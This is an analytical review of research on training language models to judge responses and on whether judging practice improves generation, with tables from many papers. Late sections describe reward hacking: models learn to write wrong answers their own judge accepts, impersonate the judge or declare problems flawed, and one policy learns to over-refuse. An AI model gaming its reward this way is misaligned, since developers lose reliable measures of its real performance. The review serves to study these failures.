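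3. The researchers divide the programs into groups of four and keep the groups that contain both correct and incorrect programs. This left 37,000 groups for their main model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking.
4. The model reads a problem and its four programs, and ranks them from best to worst.
5. GRPO compares eight rankings of the same group and updates the model.

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all pairs $(i,j)$ in which program $i$ is correct and program $j$ is incorrect. The reward is the share of these pairs that the ranking puts in the right order:

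$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{pos}(i) < \mathrm{pos}(j)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is the position of program $i$ in the ranking. An invalid ranking earns −1. Suppose programs 1 and 3 are correct and the model ranks the four as 1, 2, 3, 4. Three of the four pairs are in the right order and only the pair of 3 and 2 is reversed, so the reward is 0.75.

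The programs and their labels stay fixed throughout training, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues had the model write new solutions at every step. Jiao and colleagues then tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from 2025. For the best-of-four score, the model writes four programs, ranks them and submits the one it ranks first. The ranking-quality score is NDCG, a standard measure that gives more weight to the top positions.

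| Model that writes the programs | Model that ranks them | Single attempt (%) | Ranking quality | Best of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 65.4 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | Trained | 65.4 | 73.7 | 70.4 |
| Trained | Trained | 68.5 | 76.3 | 72.6 |

Single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.1 points, although training never rewarded the model for writing a correct program. One attempt by the trained model was about as accurate as the untrained model's best of four. The table shows a 3.9-point rise in the best-of-four score. The abstract gives 4.1, apparently because another passage lists the untrained score as 68.5%.

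The reported gain in judgement quality was 6.2, but it was only 3.6 when the trained model ranked the untrained model's programs. The other 2.6 appeared only when the trained model ranked its own programs, which were more accurate, so better programs may account for some of that 2.6.

On 131 problems, 3.1 points is only about four problems. The table also lists the untrained generator's accuracy twice for each model, and on this test the two figures differ by up to 1.2 points. The result is more convincing because single-attempt accuracy rose for all four models in the table, on both LiveCodeBench v6 and an older set of problems, by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

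Jiao and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded directly for correct programs. It scored 67.1% in a single attempt and 71.4% with the best of four, compared with 68.3% and 72.6% for DuST in the same table. They conclude that ranking is the better target, but a lead of 1.2 points amounts to fewer than two problems. It is safer to conclude that the two methods performed about equally, which agrees with the results in mathematics.

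Another version alternated between the two targets every 50 steps, and its training collapsed early. According to Jiao and colleagues, the updates on generating made the programs worse, which harmed the ranking practice. The collapse is evidence that alternating the targets makes training less stable, but not that generating itself does, since they report no collapse when they trained on generating alone. They caution that training can be sensitive to how developers sample and group the programs, to the reward and to the optimizer's settings. They don't claim to know exactly how ranking practice improves the model's programs.

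### Which kinds of judge training transfer

Supervised fine-tuning on rankings improved judging but not generation. Jiao and colleagues trained the same 30B model to imitate perfect rankings from a much larger Qwen model. Ranking quality rose from 70.1 to 73.6, almost the same as the DuST-trained model achieved when ranking the untrained model's programs, but single-attempt accuracy stayed at 65.4%. The two methods improved judging about equally but had different effects on generation, so better judgement can't be the whole reason for the transfer from judging to generation.

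Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which trains the model on judgements it sampled itself. But the supervised judge imitated another model, so the source of the examples also changed. When they applied GRPO after the supervised stage, single-attempt accuracy rose to 66.9%, still below the 68.5% for GRPO alone.

The choice of reward also affected generation. A simpler "selection" reward, given only if the top-ranked program is correct, improved ranking quality about as much as the pairwise reward. But single-attempt accuracy stayed at 65 to 66% with the selection reward, while it rose steadily to about 68% with the pairwise reward. Jiao and colleagues explain that ordering all four programs requires the model to learn more about what makes a program correct.

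Lucky guesses may be part of the explanation. In 57% of the training groups, three of the four programs are correct, so a random choice earns the selection reward 75% of the time. Across all groups, a random choice would earn the selection reward about 60% of the time, while a random ranking would earn the full pairwise reward only about 23% of the time. The selection reward therefore reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the result much more often than the pairwise reward does.

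### Judging first and then generating

If practice at judging improves generation, it may prepare a model well for ordinary training. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeRLVR*, using 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Their model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had first fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning. In the judging stage, the model reads a problem and a finished solution, without the long reasoning that led to it, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The solutions came from the model itself and from a smaller reasoning model, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones for each problem.

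JudgeRLVR consists of 145 training steps of judging, then 105 of generating. Duo and colleagues compared it mainly with 250 steps of generating on the same mathematics data. They also tried the judging stage alone, and a version whose first stage mixed judging and generating equally. They tested each model on five sets of mathematics problems and on five benchmarks covering science, programming, general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following.

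| Training | Mathematics (%) | Tokens | Other areas (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0 | 22,600 | 74.5 | 9,100 |
| Generating only | 76.1 | 23,400 | 73.7 | 9,800 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 22,400 | 77.8 | 8,500 |
| Judging, then generating | 79.8 | 14,800 | 78.1 | 9,100 |
| Mixed, then generating | 79.7 | 16,400 | 75.0 | 12,400 |

JudgeRLVR scored an average of 3.7 points higher on five mathematics tests than ordinary training on generating. Without the 9.2-point gain on one small test, the HMMT 2025 competition, the average lead would be 2.3 points. Duo and colleagues report that responses were 42% shorter, based on averaging the percentage reductions on the five tests. The average number of tokens fell by 37%.

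In the other areas, JudgeRLVR led by about 4.5 points and scored higher on all five benchmarks. Its responses weren't always shorter there. They were 12% longer on instruction following and 22% longer on logic puzzles, possibly because the model checked more constraints explicitly.

In mathematics, the version trained only on judging was about as accurate as the version trained only on generating, the third such near-tie in these studies. In the other areas, the judging-only version scored 4.1 points higher and almost matched the full method. Judging practice alone therefore produced most of the improvement outside mathematics, while the extra accuracy and shorter responses in mathematics appeared only after the generating stage.

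This does not necessarily conflict with the much shorter responses that Chen, Wang and colleagues found after training on judging alone. They compared those responses with those of a model trained to generate, and that training may have lengthened the second model's responses. Duo and colleagues' starting model also wrote far longer reasoning than the Qwen2.5 models did.

Judging first doesn't seem essential in mathematics, where the mixed version scored within 0.1 points of the full method. The mixed version did worse in other areas, particularly programming and instruction following. Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained their models on judging for 400 steps and then on generating for 600. Compared with training on generating alone, this gave slightly higher average accuracy for the two smaller models (21.6% versus 20.2%, and 29.1% versus 28.5%) but no benefit for the 7B model (38.7% versus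 38.9%).

Duo and colleagues illustrate the change in style with a simple problem, converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model trained only on generating reached the answer, (3, π/2), and then wrote several paragraphs about other angles, negative radii and degrees. The JudgeRLVR model reached the same answer in a few lines. More generally, words such as "but", "however" and "wait" became rarer during JudgeRLVR's generating stage. The researchers report this count only for JudgeRLVR, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training would have changed the frequency of these words.

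### A critic trained on preference labels

The experiments so far used correctness labels, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, used preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on about 40,000 preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to a question about an image, and a person or a GPT model has labelled one response as better or the two as tied. The model compares the responses and gets a reward of 0.9 if its verdict matches the label, plus 0.1 for correct formatting.

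Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7% relative to the starting model, or 3.1 points (from 54.28 to 57.38). The average includes two benchmarks that test judging, which the table below separates from the 22 that test the model's own responses. The response averages in the first three rows are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| Training | Own responses | Judging |
|---|---|---|
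| None, with instructions to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| GRPO, formatting reward only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Supervised, on the pairs with written explanations | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| GRPO on preference labels | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| GRPO on questions with known answers | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Preference labels, then questions | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Questions, then preference labels | 57.5 | 64.9 |
| Both mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |

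Training on preference labels raised the response score by 2.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the formatting reward alone, so most of the gain came from learning to judge rather than to reason in a set format. Supervised training on the same pairs made the model's responses slightly worse, which agrees with DuST's finding that imitation doesn't transfer. The gains from GRPO were smaller with other starting models, at about 1 point for each of two versions of MiMo-VL (again excluding the judging benchmarks) and 1.2 points for an 11B Llama model.

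The model trained only on preference labels was nearly as good at answering as the one trained on questions with known answers. But the question-trained model learned from 70,000 different examples, so the data differed as well as the training target. Training on questions first and then on judging gave the best responses. The reverse order, which Duo and colleagues recommend, improved responses by only 0.1 points over preference labels alone. Both studies used single runs and found differences of about a point, so neither establishes which order is best.

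Many of these preferences concern facts. The pairs come from tasks such as describing images and answering questions about them, and a response often loses because it mentions something that isn't in the image. The model has to look closely at the image to judge such a pair. Wang and colleagues think this practice improves its visual perception, which would explain why its scores also rose on perception tests, where the formatting reward brought no improvement. The tests mostly have checkable answers, so the experiment shows that preference labels can teach a model to answer more accurately, but not that practice at judging improves tone, style or other matters of taste.

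Both judging and response scores rose for about the first 200 steps of training. The judging score then began to fluctuate, and the response score peaked around step 350 and declined. Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible cause, though the decline appeared in a single run. A developer who monitored only the judging reward might miss such a decline.

### Training on generating and testing judgement

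Transfer in the other direction is less reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked each of their models whether solutions written by another model were correct, and measured how often they were right (in percent):

| Model | Untrained | Trained to generate | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

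They conclude that learning to generate doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in judging. That fits the two smaller models, but the 7B model improved nearly as much from training on generating as from training on judging. In the visual experiment, training on questions with known answers lowered the judging score from 62.0 to 57.2. These results are consistent with the solve-to-judge gap, in which models misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

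The link between generating well and judging well may depend on the kind of judgement. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared models trained with verifiable rewards in different domains. Models that performed better in their own domain tended to be better at outcome-based judging (correlation 0.63) but worse at process-based judging, which examines the reasoning (−0.53). The negative correlation might arise because a reward for the final answer doesn't require sound reasoning, but a correlation across models can't show that the training caused the worse judging.

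For subjective tasks, the available evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning and DPO rather than reinforcement learning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) followed two families of 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through both kinds of training and tested them as writers and judges of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured with a model from the other family, was 7 to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models' stories and 24 to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr models' stories.

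Training these models on generating changed how they wrote but hardly changed their taste as judges. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. But training did make their judgements more sensitive to the stories' length and less consistent when the stories swapped places. When asked which text was "more creative", trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

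## Experiments that train judging and generation together

A model can get worse at judging while it trains on generation, and vice versa. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, a model trained on preference labels became a worse judge after its training switched to answering questions. Joint training covers both skills in one loop. It can also remove the need for a separate reward model, because the model can score its own responses. However, if the model scores a poor response too highly, training can reinforce that response.

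How far such mistakes can spread depends on the anchor, the outside source of truth that decides at least some of the rewards. Some joint systems use a rule or a human label to decide every reward, while others check the model only for agreement with itself. A separate problem is that training can be unstable. The version of DuST that alternated between ranking programs and writing them collapsed early.

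### Checked answers as judging exercises

When problems have known answers, a rule that checks answers can provide the training signal for both judging and generation. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary GRPO on such problems, using a rule to check each of the model's answers. Developers usually discard these answers after the update, but SPARK turns them into exercises in which the model decides whether one answer is correct, picks the better of two, or repairs a wrong one. The judging exercises need no human labels because the rule has already checked the answers.

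The researchers trained a 7B model that reads images and a 7B text model, and compared SPARK with partial versions. These are average scores in percent:

| Training | Image model, mathematics | Image model, judging | Text model, mathematics | Text model, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Generating only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
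| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

Adding judging to generating raised the mathematics scores by about 1.4 points and the judging scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points. SPARK scored higher still, especially on the text model's judging. Unlike the "both" version, it makes its exercises from the model's latest answers and adds the repair exercises, so the table doesn't show which change mattered. Training only on judging made the text model worse at judging, which Liu, Zang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

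SPARK's mathematics scores also seem to include an extra step at test time, in which the model judges its own answer and tries again if it finds a mistake. With this step, the image model trained only on generating scored 56.6%, which would cut SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. The untrained model's score fell from 49.1% to 39.9% with the step because it often misjudged its answers.

The paper describes a loop in which better judging gives the policy better gradients. But the reward for an answer always comes from the rule, so better judging can help only indirectly, through the weights that the two skills share, and the model's misjudgements can't corrupt its rewards. The paper calls the method stable, but these results are about accuracy, not the stability of training runs.

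### A rubric writer and a judge trained in turns

For tasks without a checkable answer, preference labels can supply the reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two 8B models together as Rubric-ARM. The rubric writer reads only the prompt and lists criteria for a good response. The judge reads the prompt, the criteria and two responses, then decides which response is better. Both models earn a reward when the verdict matches the label, and the judge earns a little more for addressing every criterion. Because the rubric writer never sees the responses, it can't simply name the preferred one.

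One prompt describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. A JudgeLRM model preferred a response about war in general. Rubric-ARM's first criterion was that the response must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the correct response.

If both models changed at once, each would be learning from a moving target. Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore train the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then the reverse, and repeat. They justify starting with the judge by comparing the noise in the two kinds of update. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct verdict given a rubric, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the verdict and the rubric. The variances of the gradient estimates are

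$$V_{\text{judge}} = p(1-p)\,\|u_j\|^2, \qquad V_{\text{rubric}} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\,\|u_r\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big).$$

The additional term for the rubric writer arises because different rubrics pull the update in different directions. The rubric writer's updates are noisier unless $\|u_r\|$ is too small compared with $\|u_j\|$. For example, if $p = 0.7$ and the additional term is half the average of $p^2\|u_r\|^2$, $\|u_r\|$ has to be at least 68% of $\|u_j\|$. However, the formula for the judge treats its written reasoning as fixed, so it omits a source of noise that a real judge has. Even if the rubric writer's updates are noisier, it doesn't strictly follow that the judge should be trained first.

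An ablation gives some support for that order. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across ten sets of response pairs when the judge was trained first and 72.4% when the rubric writer was. But most of the gap comes from one set, on following precise instructions, where training the rubric writer first lowered the score from 41.9% to 24.4%. Across the other nine, the averages were 78.4% and 77.6%. Neither the theory nor the ablations compare updating the models in turn with updating both at once, so the claim that alternating makes training more stable is largely untested.

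Once trained, Rubric-ARM also worked as a source of rewards for a third model, which learned to write responses while Rubric-ARM stayed fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, averaged 55.4 on tests of chat and instruction following, compared with 52.3 when trained on RM-R1's verdicts and 46.8 before training. In a separate experiment with repeated DPO, the average score rose in each of three rounds, so there was no sign of over-optimization yet.

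### Two models that discuss each pair

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, bring the writing of responses into the loop. Their system, PrefMind, starts with two copies of the same image-and-text model, called the Generator and the Critic, and trains them on 39,369 labelled pairs. Each pair goes through the following steps:

1. The Critic writes a critique of the two responses and picks one.
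2. The Generator reads the critique, but not the Critic's choice, and makes its own judgement.
3. The Critic reads the Generator's comments and revises its verdict.
4. If the Generator and the revised Critic both agree with the label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred response.
5. The Critic compares the new version with the original, in random order and without being told which is which. Its choice decides the Generator's reward for writing.

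Each judgement earns +1 if it matches the human label and −1 if it doesn't, with adjustments that reward useful feedback. For example, if the Critic is right at first but switches to the wrong response after reading a correct comment from the Generator, the Critic's revision earns −2 in total. The Generator earns −1 despite being right, because its comment didn't prevent the switch. The improved responses have no human labels, so the reward for writing them depends on a Critic that learned from labels on other pairs.

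The researchers tested three sizes of model. The judging scores are percentages averaged over seven sets of pairs:

| Size | Untrained model | PrefMind Generator | PrefMind Critic | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.4 | 64.5 | 73.2 | 69.8 |
| 4B | 69.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 8B | 68.0 | 72.8 | 72.2 | 77.7 |

The response scores are averages over eight tests, three of them on safety:

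| Size | Untrained model | PrefMind Generator | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.9 | 59.3 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| 4B | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| 8B | 72.9 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 |

PrefMind produced the best responses at 4B and 8B, but at 2B it did worse than GRPO and DPO. At 4B, the models trained with PPO and GRPO judged responses more accurately than PrefMind, yet their own responses improved less. Zou and colleagues conclude that ranking responses accurately doesn't guarantee writing good ones.

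PrefMind's average is higher than GRPO's only because of one test, which counts a response only if it is both safe and useful. On that test, the 4B GRPO policy fell from 40.7 to 9.6, apparently because it had learned to refuse too much. Without it, GRPO would average 79.2 and PrefMind 77.5. On the five tests that don't concern safety, the two are practically equal. PrefMind's lead over PPO is smaller but remains when the same test is excluded, at 77.5 to 76.1. The evidence for the conclusion is therefore mixed, and it comes from one training run per method.

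The ablations point the same way, though. The Generator's loss combines the two targets,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{judging}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generating}},$$

with $\beta = 0.75$ by default. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ to 0.5 for the 4B model, which gives the targets equal weight, judgements during training became 1.3 to 1.5 points more accurate, but the responses improved less. In another version, the Generator wrote its response from scratch, without the discussion or the preferred response to build on. At 8B, its judging accuracy was 76.3%, above the full system's 72.8%, while its response score was lower, at 74.7 against 76.4.

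In training, the Critic's verdicts were right less often after the discussion than before it, because the Generator's replies sometimes led it to change a correct judgement. The benefit for writing may come from the critiques, or from starting with a response that people already liked.

Responses also improved more with two separate models than with one. A single 4B model playing both roles judged nearly as well as the pair (72.5 and 74.8% in the two roles, against 72.7 and 76.9%), but its response score rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the pair.

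### One model as player and referee

URPO nevertheless puts both roles into one model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, mix three kinds of data in each batch, and each kind has its own reward. A rule checks the answers to mathematics and programming problems. For preference data, the model scores several responses at once, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

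$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for response $i$ and $g_i$ reflects its place in the labelled ranking. If the correct order is A, B, C and the model gives scores of 8, 5 and 6, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so the reward is 1/3.

Responses to open-ended instructions can't be checked against an external source, so the model scores them itself. It writes eight responses to each instruction, reads them all in a single prompt, and gives each a score that serves as its reward. The model trains only on preference data and checkable problems for the first 100 steps, to avoid learning from its own scores while it is still a poor judge.

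Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures. The chat column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, with GPT-4o judging the responses.

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Judging (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| Preferences and problems | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| Preferences and instructions | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| Problems and instructions | not reported | not reported | 62.4 |
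| All three | 44.8 | 35.7 | not reported |

The model needs preference labels to become a good judge. Without them, it scored 62.4% on RewardBench, only 5 points better than before training, so practice at generating responses was a poor substitute for them. The model that practised judging and mathematics without open-ended instructions got 10 points worse at chat. Judging practice didn't carry over to chat in that run, although the mathematics problems may have caused the loss.

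With a separately trained generative reward model, ordinary GRPO reached 42.2 in chat and 32.7 in mathematics. The reward model scored 83.6% on RewardBench. The paper's abstract reports that URPO beat all three figures, but its results come from different models. The RewardBench score of 85.2% belongs to the model trained on the mixture without open-ended instructions, which never rewarded its own responses. The table therefore can't show whether a model's judging gets better or worse while it grades its own responses.

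URPO outperformed the separate reward model in chat on all four starting models, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. In mathematics, its lead was 3 points on the original model, 1 point on a Llama model and close to zero on the other two. Stability also depended on the starting model. Training collapsed on the standard Llama 3.1 8B, so Lu and colleagues had to switch to a version with extra training on reasoning.

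### A judge rewarded for agreeing with itself

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains on prompts alone, with no labels or reference answers. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four responses and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The judge's reward for a verdict is +1 if the chosen response has more wins overall than the other, −1 if it has fewer, and 0 if they are tied, as in a simple preference cycle.

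This rewards the judge for agreeing with its own majority, which can remove random errors but reinforces systematic ones. Suppose the judge picks the worse of two responses in three out of four verdicts, and that response also ranks higher overall. The three mistakes earn +1 and the correct verdict earns −1. If the judge has a completely consistent bias, say towards cheerful openings, every verdict earns +1, so GRPO doesn't correct the bias.

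Ou and colleagues guard against two biases they knew to look for. To limit position bias, they have the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders. To control length, they count a win only if the two responses differ by less than about 20% in length, and they give shorter winners more credit. Without the length control, summaries grew from around 600 tokens to over 1,000 within a few dozen steps. The judge came to favor whichever response was second when it compared pairs in only one order.

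The measured results were good. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4 to 59.9%, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries and stories to the original model's about 62% of the time. The ablations show what each reward added:

| Version | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4 |
| Reward for judging only | 51.5 |
| Reward for writing only | 54.5 |
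| Both rewards | 59.9 |

Training the judge improved responses only when its verdicts were also used to reward the writer. Training on judging alone slightly lowered response quality, unlike in the DuST and JudgeRLVR experiments on mathematics and programming. This is some of the little evidence on whether judging practice transfers to open-ended writing, but the judge was trained to agree with itself, and one trained on human labels might transfer better. The ablations measure only the responses, so they don't show whether the judge became more accurate or just more consistent.

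GPT-4 Turbo gave similar results to GPT-4o as the evaluator, but two models from the same company may well share weaknesses. Training against an outside reference can also work worse than training without one. Ou and colleagues trained another policy to maximize ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap, against human-written summaries. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's and lost 99% of the comparisons.

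### How self-rewarded models drift

SERL ran for only about 48 steps, on tasks that have no correct answers to expose a drift. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used mathematics problems, which do have correct answers. It trained Qwen3 models on the verdicts of a judge that could not see those answers, and tracked the models' true accuracy with a hidden check. The models worked with their reasoning suppressed, which made school-level problems hard for them. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. This reward hacking appeared with all three random seeds.

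Judges from other model families also accepted many of the errors, and a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of them. Training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem. This weakens the idea that a self-rewarding system is safe if an unrelated evaluator rates its outputs highly.

The better a model is at a task, the less it can overrate its own answers. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 minus accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. The gap can reach 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 5 for one that is right 95% of the time. Self-reward is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model does badly, which are also the ones where developers most want improvement.

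Drift can also begin after training has improved accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose strongly at first, but when training continued well past that point, it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% or even 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early would also have avoided it, but the reward would still have been exploitable.

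A small anchor may thus be enough, and some self-judgement can be harmless if a firmer reward dominates. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent that carries out multi-step tasks judges whether its steps follow its own strategy, and this judgement adds a small amount to the reward for completing the task. The accuracy of these self-judgements, as checked by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps, the opposite of what happened in Zhou's experiment. Some of that rise could be because the agent's behavior became easier to judge.

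Another option is to train an opponent that looks for mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model rewarded by a language-model judge alone began to impersonate the judge in its answers and to declare problems flawed, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Debate with a second model reduced this reward hacking. But the researchers found it hard to tell from the reward when debate training had settled, because the win rate between two models can stay level while both keep changing their strategies. A flat reward curve is therefore weaker evidence that a run is stable in joint training than when a judge is trained on fixed labels.

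## Reports from full training runs and the practices they recommend

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, on small models. A developer preparing a model for release combines many rewards and datasets, and some faults appear only in combination. Technical reports on such runs show what happens under real conditions, but they rarely include a control run, because repeating a large run with one change is expensive. Developers also choose which problems to disclose.

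### A judge for Indian languages

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) give an unusually open account of training that went partly wrong. Their company, Gnani.AI, adapted NVIDIA's open 30B model Nemotron 3 Nano to eight Indian languages. After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the team trained a judge to reward responses to open-ended prompts.

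Two models each wrote one response per prompt, and Google's Gemini Flash rated which was better on a seven-point scale. This gave 98,327 labelled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Some prompts were translated and others were native, in a 70:30 split, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind was the majority. The judge, built on a 26B Gemma model, reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and must then choose one.

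A correct preference earns 4 points, minus a penalty for inaccurate scores. If the preference strength and both helpfulness scores are each off by one point, the penalty is 1.2 and the reward is 2.8. An unreadable verdict earns −8. The penalty matters because in 78% of groups every sampled judgement preferred the same response, so rewarding the verdict alone would have given no signal in those groups.

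The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235B judge from NVIDIA. Most of the lead came from hard pairs, where style and substance conflict. But when Raj and colleagues limited judgements to 4,096 tokens, the judge's JudgeBench score fell from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgements ended before the verdict. They didn't check the judge against human preferences in Indian languages, so its accuracy in those languages is uncertain.

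Training the policy on the judge's verdicts raised its score by 13.2 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These gains are relative to the policy before this stage, not to a policy trained for as long on another reward. The policy also left fewer responses empty or unfinished, which may explain part of the improvement.

The policy became much worse at tasks that call for a bare answer. On tests that ask for a short passage from a text, it found the right words about as often as before, but it put them in a sentence and lost 24 to 38 points for the extra words. In translation into English, the share of responses in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy copied the source text.

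### The length bonus and the failed mixture

The judge read only the final answer, so its verdicts did not control the length of the reasoning. When the team added a reward for the shortest reasoning in each group, the mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose. A second design rewarded reasoning close to a target length, but it still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The team finally chose a penalty only for reasoning longer than a generous limit.

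They also tried to protect the policy's other skills by mixing checkable problems back in. The judge scored responses to 70% of the prompts, and a program marked answers to the other 30% right or wrong. The training system discarded every group of 16 responses with identical rewards. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time, that removes 44% of groups, but at 80% it removes fewer than 3%. The policy almost always solved or almost always failed about 40% of the checkable problems. The system discarded 35 to 49% of the checkable groups and none of the judged ones, so the actual mixture was about 80% judged and 20% checkable. Each step took 2.27 times as long as in training with the judge alone, and the team stopped the run after 30 steps. They noticed the problem late because they were monitoring only the judged prompts.

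The judged groups were all kept because the judge had to prefer one response in every comparison. Having to choose produces different rewards even when the responses are equally good, so a group that is kept isn't necessarily informative.

The team repaired much of the damage by on-policy distillation. The method is much like the self-distillation that Hong and colleagues used for judges, except that the teacher was the policy from before the judge stage. Distillation recovered 81% of the losses on the six worst-affected tests, although its prompts included no extraction or translation. The distilled policy kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gain in programming, but lost 2.6 points on an instruction-following test. Averaging the weights of the two models recovered 41% of the loss in extraction, compared with 84% for distillation.

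None of this is in the released model, whose reinforcement learning used only checkable tasks. Raj and colleagues present the judge stage as research and published it partly because its failures may be useful to others. The released model has a similar fault. Its rewards were verifiable but didn't require an answer in the language of the question, and the share of Indian-language extraction questions that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The researchers recommend tracking habits that the reward doesn't cover alongside accuracy, and measuring how much each source of reward contributes after filtering.

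### How laboratories reward open-ended responses

Large laboratories have made different choices and mostly give brief reasons for them. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward. Qwen's developers used rules where they could, because precise rules help prevent reward hacking. For prompts with a reference answer, a 72B Qwen model compared the response with that answer, which avoids rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. For the remaining prompts, they used a scalar reward model trained on human preferences.

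DeepSeek has moved away from scalar reward models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave itself feedback on open-ended questions by voting. Six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0% to 89.6%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) gives an example where DeepSeek's scalar model was biased and its generative judge was more robust, but also shows the generative judge failing because it couldn't assess real-time information. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. The policy judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and generate together. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with few human labels, but its description of the method includes no controlled comparison.

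In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI also made the policy its own judge. The model first learned to judge through supervised fine-tuning on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compared pairs of its own responses using rubrics, some written specifically to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot kept updating the judge with the policy's responses to prompts with checkable answers, to ground its more subjective judgements in facts. Purely self-rewarding systems lack this grounding, although the report doesn't measure its effect separately.

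For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used GRPO to train a separate judge, starting from a 235B Qwen model that already wrote long reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites earlier papers for the claim that generative judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. The judge's reward was minus the total error in its two helpfulness scores and its ranking, with a deduction of 10 for bad formatting. During training, its accuracy rose steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test.

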